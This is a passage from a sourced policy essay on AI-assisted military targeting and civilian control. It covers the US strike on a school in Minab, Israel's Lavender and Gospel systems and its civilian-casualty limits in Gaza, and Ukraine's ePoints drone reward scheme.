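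Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, sees a broader failure to set goals. He told O'Connor that the targeting systems produce as many potential targets as possible but do not assess whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders have confused producing targets with winning. On 11 March, with about 5,500 targets hit, Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". American forces hit roughly 7,500 more in the next four weeks. In July, according to Axios, Cooper told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November.

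### The offices that reviewed civilian harm

The Pentagon had created a programme in 2022, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, to reduce errors of this kind. It called for closer planning before an attack, including maps of where civilians were and analysis of the risks to them. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force, widened the categories of targets, inflated threat assessments and fired inspectors general.

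Hegseth went against military advice when he ordered the programme cut. He polled the top commanders in 2025, and all of them said he should keep it intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). Several senior officers tried to persuade him that it was useful and did not distract from fighting. Huntington's model suggests that officers would resist civilian limits on how they fight, but in this case they wanted to keep a safeguard that a civilian removed.

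Under the principle that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong, Hegseth could overrule the commanders. How much delay to accept to protect civilians is partly a question of goals, within the limits of the law. But whether the programme slowed commanders down was a factual question on which they had direct experience. The programme also helped officers interpret targets, because a map of civilian activity can show that a supposed naval building is full of children. Cutting it therefore changed the priority given to civilian protection and also left commanders with less information for applying whatever priority remained.

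The cuts probably made such errors harder to catch, but the programme might not have saved the school. The wrong record was still uncorrected after the programme's three years. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced total civilian deaths over the previous year, but they did not make that claim about Minab specifically. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme.

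### The investigation and the September hearing

The military opened a formal investigation in March and planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. Cooper told lawmakers on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the delay after April was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That explanation is plausible given the age of the database, but the delay postponed any public account of who ignored the alerts.

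In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe of the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. The delay kept members of Congress, who are civilian supervisors, from seeing what the executive branch knew. It is not simply a case of officers hiding their work from civilians, because elected politicians control the Pentagon.

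On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Their warning is consistent with the arithmetic above. The list included no one from the Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic, who were better placed to describe how long officers spent on each target and what the screen showed them.

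Senior politicians have mostly answered such warnings by promising that a person will decide. Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that military personnel must keep the final say on targets (Defense Daily, *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*). That principle leaves the decision to them without specifying how much checking they must do. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The most useful answers on Minab would be the name and rank of whoever could dismiss an alert, and whether that person had to give a reason.

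### Whether AI made the strikes better

The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit during the war from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made American crews safer. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, repeats his account and argues that analysts must still know when to question the machine. Threat warnings are well suited to this speed because a pilot who turns away from a nonexistent missile usually loses little.

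The argument that AI also improved the review of targets rests on the time it saves. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people can easily check the machine's labels. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that before such software his staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same people could spend about 33 times as long analysing each target, or analyse about 33 times as many targets in the same time per target as before. That choice depends on how much the force cares about errors. The record number of strikes suggests that Central Command used much of the time saved to handle more targets.

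Nobody has published the figures that would settle the matter, such as the share of struck sites that turned out to be civilian before and after Maven. The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 concerns a targeting cell's performance in an exercise, and the public summary does not give an error rate. According to older Pentagon figures reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, but these date from 2024 or earlier and the software has improved greatly since. Larry Lewis, who advised the government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because a military that does not measure them cannot tell whether its tools help. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies do not supply them.

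Such a feature might have helped at Minab. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Semafor reported that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. This comparison might well have found the school. But if CNN's sources are right, the platform was already warning users to re-verify old intelligence, and another alert would have made a difference only if an officer had to resolve it before the strike could go ahead.

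## Israel's target-generation systems and the limits on civilian deaths in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli officers approved many strikes that they expected to kill civilians, under orders that set how many civilian deaths they could accept without asking a superior. The campaign began after 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Much of the argument since then has been about Lavender and the Gospel, two pieces of software that helped officers find people and buildings to attack, but the orders determined how many of those attacks could go ahead.

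### Scores for people and suggestions of buildings

Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine (*‘Lavender’*, 2024) that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers supplied data on known militants, and the software searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool much like it, used positive unlabelled learning, in which only members of one group are labelled in the training data and nobody has checked who among the rest is a civilian. A militant's brother, a police officer or someone using a militant's old phone may look like a militant in such data.

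Officers then chose the score above which a person became a possible target. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said of such a tool, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered a particular place. According to +972's sources, this was usually his family home, because men were easiest to find there.

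The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, dealt with buildings. Israel's military, the IDF (2024), says on a page it updated in October 2026 that the Gospel combines large datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel had sped up the search for targets while reducing civilian casualties.

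+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* divides the sites that Israel bombed into ordinary military targets, tunnels, militants' homes and "power targets". The power targets included high-rises and public buildings, and intelligence sources said Israel bombed them mainly so that shocked civilians would put pressure on Hamas. The military said half of the 2,687 targets it hit in the first five days were power targets, and that all of them had a legitimate military purpose. One source described being asked to look for towers in which Hamas used half a floor. Software can help find such towers, but destroying a whole tower to influence the people of Gaza is a choice about how to win the war, and the law restricts that choice whoever makes it.

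### The list, the errors and the review

The IDF disputes most of what the officers said about Lavender.

| | +972's sources | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the list | Up to 37,000 people marked at its peak | Lavender is a database, not a list of operatives eligible for attack |
| Errors | About 10% in a sample of several hundred | Gives no error rate, but says it regularly updates and verifies the data |
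| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was a man | An analyst must examine each target independently, and an authorised officer must approve it |
| Civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 allowed for any junior militant | Officers assess each strike individually, not by category |

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF went further and denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, whose speaker described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". The denial could be true of the database the military calls Lavender if a different tool produced the scores. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

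A later New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), helps explain the conflicting accounts. Reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, 16 of whom described databases, including one called Lavender, that listed suspects' phone numbers and addresses. Some units confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Its written procedure may well require an independent check, as it says, but at least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit.

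A 10 per cent error rate in a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The list grew and shrank as officers moved the threshold, and the sample they checked about two weeks into the war doesn't show how accurate it was at other settings. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the data team also said the training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry as operatives. A reviewer who used the same definition would have marked them as correct results.

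At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 17 twelve-hour days. The check could catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's phone. B. said the second kind of error was the most common. The officers knew about the error rate, and nobody required them to look at evidence that might have contradicted the score, so "automation bias" does not describe this well. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one of them said. Another thought that only a senior commander was worth an analyst's time. Someone had decided to accept the errors rather than spend more time checking junior targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such tools structure a decision before a person gets involved, and in this case the army's instructions did so too.

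It is unclear how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked in this way. Some of +972's sources said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said the army began tracking tens of thousands of men weeks later. Another said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs.

### The limits and who could approve more

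The best evidence on the limits comes from Kingsley's investigation, because the reporters reviewed military orders and verified them with officers. The IDF had four risk levels, which allowed for no civilian deaths, up to five, up to 10 or up to 20. At 1 p.m. on 7 October its leadership made 20 the standard and authorized mid-ranking officers to approve such strikes.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Many strikes approved only if officers expected no civilian deaths; sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
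| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers can risk up to 20 civilians in each strike |
| 8 October | All strikes together can endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | Daily limit removed |
| 5 November | Special permission needed above 10 for low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed above 10 for nearly all targets except the most senior commanders |

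The order of 7 October also let officers attack the lowest-ranking fighters, whom the military had seldom pursued in earlier wars, and made warning shots optional. Officers needed a senior commander's approval to attack targets too close to a sensitive site such as a school, but commanders regularly gave it.

+972's sources gave slightly different limits on civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants. One said 20 and another said 15, while B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and then rose again. Local instructions may at times have been stricter than the general order, or the sources may have remembered it differently.

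The limits on civilian deaths were much higher for strikes on senior commanders. Four officers told the Times that Israel occasionally allowed strikes endangering more than 100 civilians if senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, approved. One of these strikes, in late October 2023, killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander, and at least 125 other people by Airwars' estimate. An IDF press release quoted by Lawfare described a wide-scale strike on the battalion's fighters and tunnels, so the officers who approved it may have counted damage to these as military gain in addition to Biari's death. A source told +972 that the army had accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill another commander, Ayman Nofal. The published accounts do not make clear who could approve a strike expected to kill between 21 and 100 civilians.

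The IDF acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement, but said that its methods remained lawful in a war "hardly comparable" to others. It also claims to assess each strike individually. This could be true even with a limit of 20 civilian deaths, if the limit only lets an officer approve a strike without a superior's approval after weighing its military value against the expected deaths. But an officer who served in a target operations room, whom +972 calls A., said that in practice nobody did this weighing for junior targets and that "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

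### What ministers decided

Israel's cabinet held its first meeting of 7 October at 1 p.m. The Times of Israel's *‘Ignore them’* describes reported minutes of that day's meetings, which Channel 12 published two years later. The defence minister, Yoav Gallant, said that "every legal target in Gaza will be attacked". At a wider meeting at 6 p.m., the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told ministers, "Our response won't be proportional either." He may have meant only that the response would be much larger than the attack, not that it would break the legal rule of proportionality.

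Ministers therefore heard a very broad aim, and Gallant set one. Nobody discusses 20 deaths per strike in the reported quotations, and the timing suggests that the army chose the figure before the cabinet could have debated it, though Gallant might have approved it separately. But the widening of the target list was public by 12 October, when Limor (2023) reported in *From Iran and Hezbollah to Gaza and Lebanon* that the bombing would hit people who had previously had immunity.

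The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, reportedly wanted the army to strike more targets. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* summarises the journalist Nahum Barnea's account of a meeting on 9 October. Halevi said the air force was hitting 1,500 targets a day, and Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000?" When told that the army lacked the intelligence for this, he reportedly replied that he was not interested in targets and wanted houses brought down. Barnea's account relies on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, a political leader was pressing the army to strike without any predictions, and officers who lowered Lavender's threshold to find more targets were partly meeting his demand.

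Netanyahu described a more careful exchange in July 2024, before a strike on Muhammad Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing. According to JNS, he said he asked whether hostages were nearby, how much collateral damage to expect and which munitions the air force would use, and approved the strike once the answers satisfied him. Churchill put similar questions to his planners. Netanyahu did not say how many deaths he had accepted. Gaza's health ministry reported 90 dead, according to ABC News' *Israeli strike targets the Hamas military commander and kills at least 90*, while Airwars counted at least 57.

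Aharon Haliva, who headed Israeli military intelligence when the war began, said in a leaked recording that 50 Palestinians should die for every Israeli killed on 7 October, even if they were children. Michigan Public's *Ex-Israel military intelligence chief said 50,000 Gaza deaths 'necessary'* (2025) quotes him as calling this "a message for future generations". Nothing links the remark to the limits of October 2023, but it makes it hard to treat a general's casualty limit as purely technical.

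### How the limit changes the outcome

An example can separate the effect of the limit on civilian deaths from the effect of the model's accuracy. Suppose software has marked 1,000 men as junior militants and found all of them at home. Officers expect a strike to kill 4 civilians in each of 400 houses, 10 in each of another 400 and 18 in each of the last 200. These household figures are invented, but the limits are the IDF's own, and the 10 per cent error rate is the one +972's sources reported. The example assumes that errors are equally common in all the houses.

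| Limit per strike | Houses struck | Bystanders killed | Wrongly marked men killed, 10% error | Wrongly marked men killed, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 1,600 | 40 | 4 |
| 10 | 800 | 5,600 | 80 | 8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 9,200 | 100 | 10 |

With the limit at 20, a model ten times as accurate would spare 90 wrongly marked men. Lowering the limit to 10 with the old model would spare 3,620 civilians, but 180 militants would also survive. The order of 7 October settled whether to kill about 20 civilians for each additional junior militant, which no improvement in the software could have done. The table is consistent with B.'s complaint that in the week when the limit fell to five, "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it".

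Accuracy still matters more than the last two columns suggest. When the man targeted is not a militant, his family also dies for no military gain. With a 10 per cent error rate and a limit of 20, about 920 of the 9,200 bystanders die in strikes on men who are not militants.

### The estimate behind the limit

The example assumes that officers knew how many civilians were in each house, but 17 soldiers and officials told the Times that officers routinely relied on a crude estimate. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. It then assumed that the same share had left each building in the sector.

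On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. In a hypothetical case where phone use in the area had fallen by 80 per cent, the method would have estimated that about three people were in the building, and the strike would have fallen within even a limit of five civilian deaths. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were sheltering there and that at least 42 died. The military said it had been aiming at a tunnel.

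From that month, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis that the method was producing badly wrong estimates. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but little or nothing changed for several weeks. Eleven officers said the military rarely tried to count dead civilians in its reviews after strikes, so it could not tell how far off its estimates were. Without such counts, a general who tells ministers that officers are observing the limit is reporting only the number of deaths the officers predicted.

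The military counted militants, but not always honestly. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 joint investigation with the Guardian, describes an intelligence database that listed 47,653 militants by name. In May 2025, the database recorded about 8,900 of them as certainly or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths in total. The 83 per cent figure treats everyone else who died as a civilian, though the database omits militants whom nobody could identify. But even if 17,000 militants had died, as the army's Southern Command had estimated without a list of names, about 68 per cent of the dead would have been civilians. Netanyahu had claimed in 2024 that the ratio was close to one civilian for each militant. The IDF did not dispute the database figures when +972 first asked about them, but called them incorrect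 three weeks later.

According to a 2024 Israel Hayom report that the investigation cites, members of the Knesset's defence committee had already examined the army's data and concluded that the army had inflated the number of dead militants to produce a ratio of two civilians killed for every militant. If they were right, this was politicisation from below, because the false count made the existing limits look more acceptable to the people entitled to change them.

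### The American cut-off value

The United States used a similar limit, the "non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value", to decide who had to approve a strike. It was the highest number of expected civilian casualties that a given commander could accept. Adams (2017), an American officer, writes that strikes above it went to the highest levels of government. Approval could also come from a more senior officer. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war on Islamic State, recalled needing special permission for a strike expected to harm 15 civilians, which he got from General Austin at Central Command.

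Gersten said the limit on civilian deaths was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Israel allowed up to 20 for a junior militant. The two wars differed considerably, since Israel was fighting near its own towns against an enemy with tunnels under people's homes, but American officers were also bombing militants in crowded cities.

A former official told BuzzFeed News how each number corresponded to a level of command, but *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that personnel often arrived at the number through their own subjective assessments. The number could also change. Military Times (2016) reported that the Pentagon had moved approval for riskier strikes on Islamic State down from Central Command to save time, and in some areas allowed up to 10 civilian casualties.

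The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Defense Daily reported that officials were still discussing in 2021 whether to bring it back or adopt a measure without numbers. The cut-off does not appear to have returned as a general rule, though a commander could still set one in secret orders for a particular campaign. American doctrine kept a separate rule that sends decisions on sensitive targets to the defense secretary or the president. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) notes that, during the war on Iran, Hegseth publicly promised to fight without "stupid rules of engagement".

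### Speed and political responsibility

Officers have a reasonable case for approving strikes themselves. A target may move while a request goes up the chain of command, and Adams objects that the cut-off value took decisions away from the commanders with immediate tactical control. The need was especially great on 7 October, because Hamas fighters were still inside Israel and, a senior Israeli officer told the Times, the country's leaders also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

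But the limit of 20 was set in advance, and +972's sources said it saved time because of that. An officer can apply a limit chosen by ministers as quickly as one chosen by generals. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let officers approve individual strikes under a limit, but a weak reason to let them choose the limit. It is weaker still after the first days, because the army found time to impose a daily cap, remove it and later tighten the rules twice. Many of the junior militants were also at home at night with their families, and the strike could come hours after anyone had last checked who was there.

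The limit on civilian deaths also affected matters for which a government has to answer. +972's sources said that American pressure helped end the mass bombing of junior militants in their homes, and Israel faces a genocide case at the International Court of Justice. B. thought the killing would make Israelis less safe in the long run by bringing Hamas new recruits. A targeting officer has no authority to weigh those consequences against the death of one more fighter. Yet one officer told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. He resembles the "political corporal" whom Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted.

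Ministers might not have chosen a lower limit. If Barnea's account is right, Netanyahu wanted far more bombing than his generals thought they had the intelligence for, and a cabinet vote might have produced a limit above 20. The law would still have forbidden excessive civilian harm, and Israelis could have held the ministers responsible for the limit. But the public did not learn of the 7 October order until December 2024, more than 14 months after the army issued it.

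## Ukraine's points system for drone strikes

Ukraine awards drone units points for hitting enemy soldiers and equipment, which the units can exchange for weapons, under a scheme officials call Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints. A civilian ministry set the point values and published much of the list. In Gaza, by contrast, the army put numbers on civilian lives in secret orders, and ministers may never have discussed them. The Ukrainian scheme involves little AI, but few governments have stated their military goals so explicitly as numbers.

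### From a video to a new drone

A drone crew films its strike and submits the footage. Experts in a central office in Kyiv review it, using time stamps and visible destruction to decide who gets the points, as Barker (2025) reports in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In one submission, the first video came from the attack drone, whose camera cut out on impact, and the second came from a surveillance drone that filmed the body. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, a reviewer says his team sorts strikes into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points.

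Units spend the points in Brave1 Market, an online weapons store named after the government agency that devised the competition. At first they had to convert points into cash. Now they order from manufacturers, and a state system called DOT-Chain Defence pays for and delivers the orders, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. In June 2025, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's unmanned forces, said a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points, one with a thermal camera 4.5, and a "vampire" bomber 43. His former brigade had earned more than 25,000 points in May and traded them for 600 vampires.

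### Who sets the values

Officials have changed the values repeatedly since a trial version began in August 2024.

| Date | Russian soldier killed | Other values reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 2 | |
| October 2024 | 6 | By mid-2025: tank destroyed 40, tank damaged 20, rocket launcher up to 50 |
| September 2025 | 12 | By October: soldier wounded 8, drone operator killed 25 or wounded 15, soldier captured 120, rocket launcher up to 70 |
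| April 2026 | 12 | Drone operator worth twice an infantryman |
| December 2026 | No new figure | Jet-powered drone worth five times an ordinary Shahed-type drone |

The sources disagree on some dates. Barker puts the rise from 6 to 12 points in May 2025, but the BBC still reported 6 that July, and a government page, Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, says the reward doubled in September. The April 2026 change is also odd, because a drone operator had already been worth slightly more than two infantrymen the previous autumn. By May 2026 the full list was classified, so outsiders cannot check it. Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement* reports that Brave1's director, Andrii Hrytseniuk, still cited 12 points for a casualty and 20 or 40 for a tank as examples.

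Accounts are less clear about who sets the point values. The government does, according to Root Nation's *Gamified "Drone Army Bonus System" Goes Viral Among Ukrainian Troops*. Low (2026), introducing a Business Insider report, attributes the changes to the high command. Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped devise the scheme as minister of digital transformation, told the BBC that his side could use the data to propose changes, "but the foundation is always military strategy". Brave1 includes both government and military experts. Officers therefore seem to have real influence, but no published procedure shows whether the commander-in-chief can veto a value or whether brigade commanders can request a new one.

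In August 2025 the State Special Communications Service handed administration of the scheme to the digital and defence ministries, the defence procurement agency and Brave1, according to Mezha's *"E-points" for destroyed Russian equipment will now be overseen*.

In Huntington's model, officers decide whether a drone crew should go after tanks or infantry, but Ukraine's civilian officials influence that choice through procurement. They do not order attacks, and a brigade's commander still assigns its missions, but the brigade's next delivery of drones depends partly on how well those missions match the points list.

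### How a new value changes a crew's choice

The points list is an unusually literal example of what economists call specifying the payoffs. In an example with invented odds, a crew can spend a day either watching a road, where it has a 20 per cent chance of destroying a tank, or searching a tree line, where it can expect to kill one soldier. A tank is worth 40 points, so watching the road earns 8 points on average.

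| Value of a soldier | Expected points from the road | Expected points from the tree line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 |

When the value rises from 6 to 12 points, the tree line starts to earn more than the road, though the crew's chances are the same as before. At 2025 prices, the road earns enough points for about six basic drones, and the tree line now earns enough for nine. If the crew's commander expects a tank attack and still sends it to the road, the unit earns about three fewer drones.

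The value also determines whether killing an infantryman earns a unit enough points to replace the drones it used. Yuriy Fedorenko, the commander of the Achilles drone regiment, estimated that Ukraine needs at least two attack drones for every Russian infantryman. Two basic drones cost 2.6 points, so a kill at the original value of 2 points would not have replaced them. A kill left a surplus of 3.4 points when the value was 6, and 9.4 points when it was 12.

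The reward for taking prisoners serves a more plainly political aim, because Ukraine exchanges them for its own captured soldiers. A capture earns ten times as many points as a kill. If a crew has to give up a sure kill to attempt a capture, and the soldier escapes whenever the attempt fails, the attempt earns more points on average when its chance of success is above 10 per cent. A crew thinking only of its own safety might never take that chance. The points system in effect turns the government's interest in getting its soldiers back into a threshold that a drone pilot can apply.

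### The ministry's case

Fedorov first argues that Ukraine never has enough drones, so the ministry wants them to go to the units that use them best. Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model* describes a little-known brigade whose drone teams often ranked in the top ten and no longer had to raise money from the public. Units also choose their own equipment, and the government learns from their choices what works in combat and what to order in bulk.

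Delivery has become faster. Kabachynskyi reported waits of two weeks to a month in 2025. Mukhina (2026) reports in *What do front-line units pick most* that by November 2026, goods in stock arrived in about eight days and units had ordered more than $2 billion worth.

The ministry can also redirect effort quickly by changing what it rewards. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," Fedorov told the BBC. When Russia began sending forward one, two or three men at a time, officials doubled the reward for hitting them. In March 2026 they added snipers, army aviation and the mobile crews that shoot down drones to the system, and introduced a multiplier for inventive uses of unmanned systems (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Updated e-Points system*). On 4 December they raised the reward for downing Russia's jet-powered drones (Laichter 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold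 reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

The effect of the points themselves is harder to measure. Drone units reported more than 18,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded in September 2025, twice the figure for October 2024. But the number of drone units in the competition had just risen from 95 to 400, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (2025), and Russia was relying more on infantry, so crews had more soldiers to hit. To isolate the effect of the points, the ministry would need to compare similar units inside and outside the scheme, but about 95 per cent of drone units were taking part by spring 2026.

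The third argument for the scheme is that the videos give commanders evidence of what a unit destroyed. In most wars, commanders have had to take the unit's word for it. Two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the videos can also help enforce the law of war, because investigators can see what the crew saw. They concede that a unit might not submit footage of a questionable strike, and that the rewards might tempt crews to attack on incomplete intelligence. In the submission that The Washington Post describes, the soldier threw his hands above his head and began to run before the drone hit him. Raised hands can be a sign of surrender or of panic, and nobody has reported whether the reviewers considered if he was surrendering. Bird and Lukomski note that the scheme does not appear designed to second-guess a crew's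 decisions.

### Complaints from the front

The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed answers. A soldier from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade said that his comrades were worn out and that the rewards helped. Another, Dymytro, said units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and deliberately attacked vehicles that others had already disabled. They have a reason to do so, because the list gives 20 points more for a destroyed tank than for a damaged one. Some of those second strikes are useful, because the Russians might otherwise recover and repair the tank, but a video cannot show whether the drone was needed more elsewhere.

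A drone commander known as Stun told Barker about similar arguments over credit, in which several units claimed the same vehicle in online chats. He denied that his men chased points and said they went where they were needed. Commanders and soldiers told Barker that they were already motivated to fight. If so, the rewards may affect which targets crews choose more than how hard they work.

The points list can also leave out valuable work. After another team destroyed a Russian armoured vehicle, a pilot called Red and his team burned the log raft it was towing, which the Russians could have used to cross a river. They earned no points for this because the scheme gives rafts no value. A commenter replying to Fedorov online compared the scheme to football in a yard, where whoever gets the ball runs at the goal and forgets to pass (dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard*). Vitaliy Deynega,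 the founder of Come Back Alive, a charity that equips the army, called it a kind of "financial pyramid" and said points could not measure a unit's performance (dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*).

Success in the scheme does build on itself, though Deynega's phrase exaggerates this. A unit that scores well can buy more drones and score better the next month, while a unit on a quiet stretch of front, or one that mostly scouts for others, falls behind. Petrov reports that in May the Security Service's Special Operations Centre "A" earned 101,074 of the 914,101 points awarded, or 11 per cent. Officials have partly answered the complaint by adding points for reconnaissance and for supply runs by ground robots. In January 2026 they were planning to add front-line infantry later.

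In June 2026 Fedorov also announced that units would receive a guaranteed minimum number of drones each month. Soldiers had asked for steadier supply, and uneven deliveries between brigades made planning hard, according to *Федоров анонсував новий стандарт забезпечення Сил оборони дронами* (Алєксєєв, 2026). In the announcement, he did not blame the points system for the unevenness. Still, with a minimum supply, a commander can send crews on unrewarded missions without running out of drones.

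Officers disagree about whether Ukraine concentrates too much on striking Russian infantry. Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a company in a Ukrainian drone brigade, argued in early 2026 that Ukraine was fixated on foot soldiers and was losing the fight deeper behind the front. Brovdi replied that the problem was a lack of resources (Gusiev, in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*). The reward for striking infantry has risen sixfold since 2024, which would encourage the habit O'Leary described, although the dispute was not explicitly about the points.

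### Where AI comes in

People set the point values and, according to published accounts, also check the strikes. The scheme uses DELTA, the army's digital command system, to record and confirm strikes. DELTA also includes Avengers, an AI platform that automatically detects enemy objects in live video. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes this detection as a separate function and does not describe Avengers as verifying strikes. Human review is feasible even at the current volume of 6,600 strikes a day. If each check took five minutes, the work would require about 69 people on eight-hour shifts.

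AI has a clearer role in finding and hitting targets. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the software in DELTA took an average of 2.2 seconds to detect equipment and was 70 per cent accurate. Crews therefore still have a lot to check. The ministry also uses the points scheme to encourage the use of AI, since units can earn points for destroying targets with AI guidance, but the same list of values applies to strikes flown by hand.

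The third connection is training data. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukraine has used its archive of battlefield video to train DELTA. In March 2026, Ukraine also opened battlefield data to allies that want to train drone software (Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026)). The archive probably includes videos that units submitted for points, though neither report confirms this. If it does, the point values will influence what the models learn, because crews have more reason to find and film soldiers and tanks than log rafts. A civilian's decision about goals in 2025 could then affect the models' predictions years later.

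### The monthly casualty target

Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026, which gave him authority over the army's ordinary supplies as well as the points. The same month President Volodymyr Zelensky set a war aim of about 50,000 Russian losses a month. He called this the "optimal level", said it would exceed the reinforcements Russia could send, and gave the defence ministry and the army the task of guaranteeing it. Fedorov also judged results by comparing losses with reinforcements, and said in May that Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise for five months running. The April count was about 35,200 killed or incapacitated by drones, some 70 per cent of Zelensky's figure.

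Zelensky's figure of 50,000 Russian losses a month combines a goal with a prediction. Choosing to wear Russia down is up to an elected president. Whether that many losses would be enough depends on how many men Russia can recruit, which intelligence officers are better placed to estimate. The previous autumn, Fedorenko had put the necessary figure at 25,000, reasoning that Russia was mobilising about that many. Zelensky may have wanted a wide margin or had newer estimates, but he did not publish his calculation. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst in Vienna, told The Washington Post that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but would still not run out of manpower.

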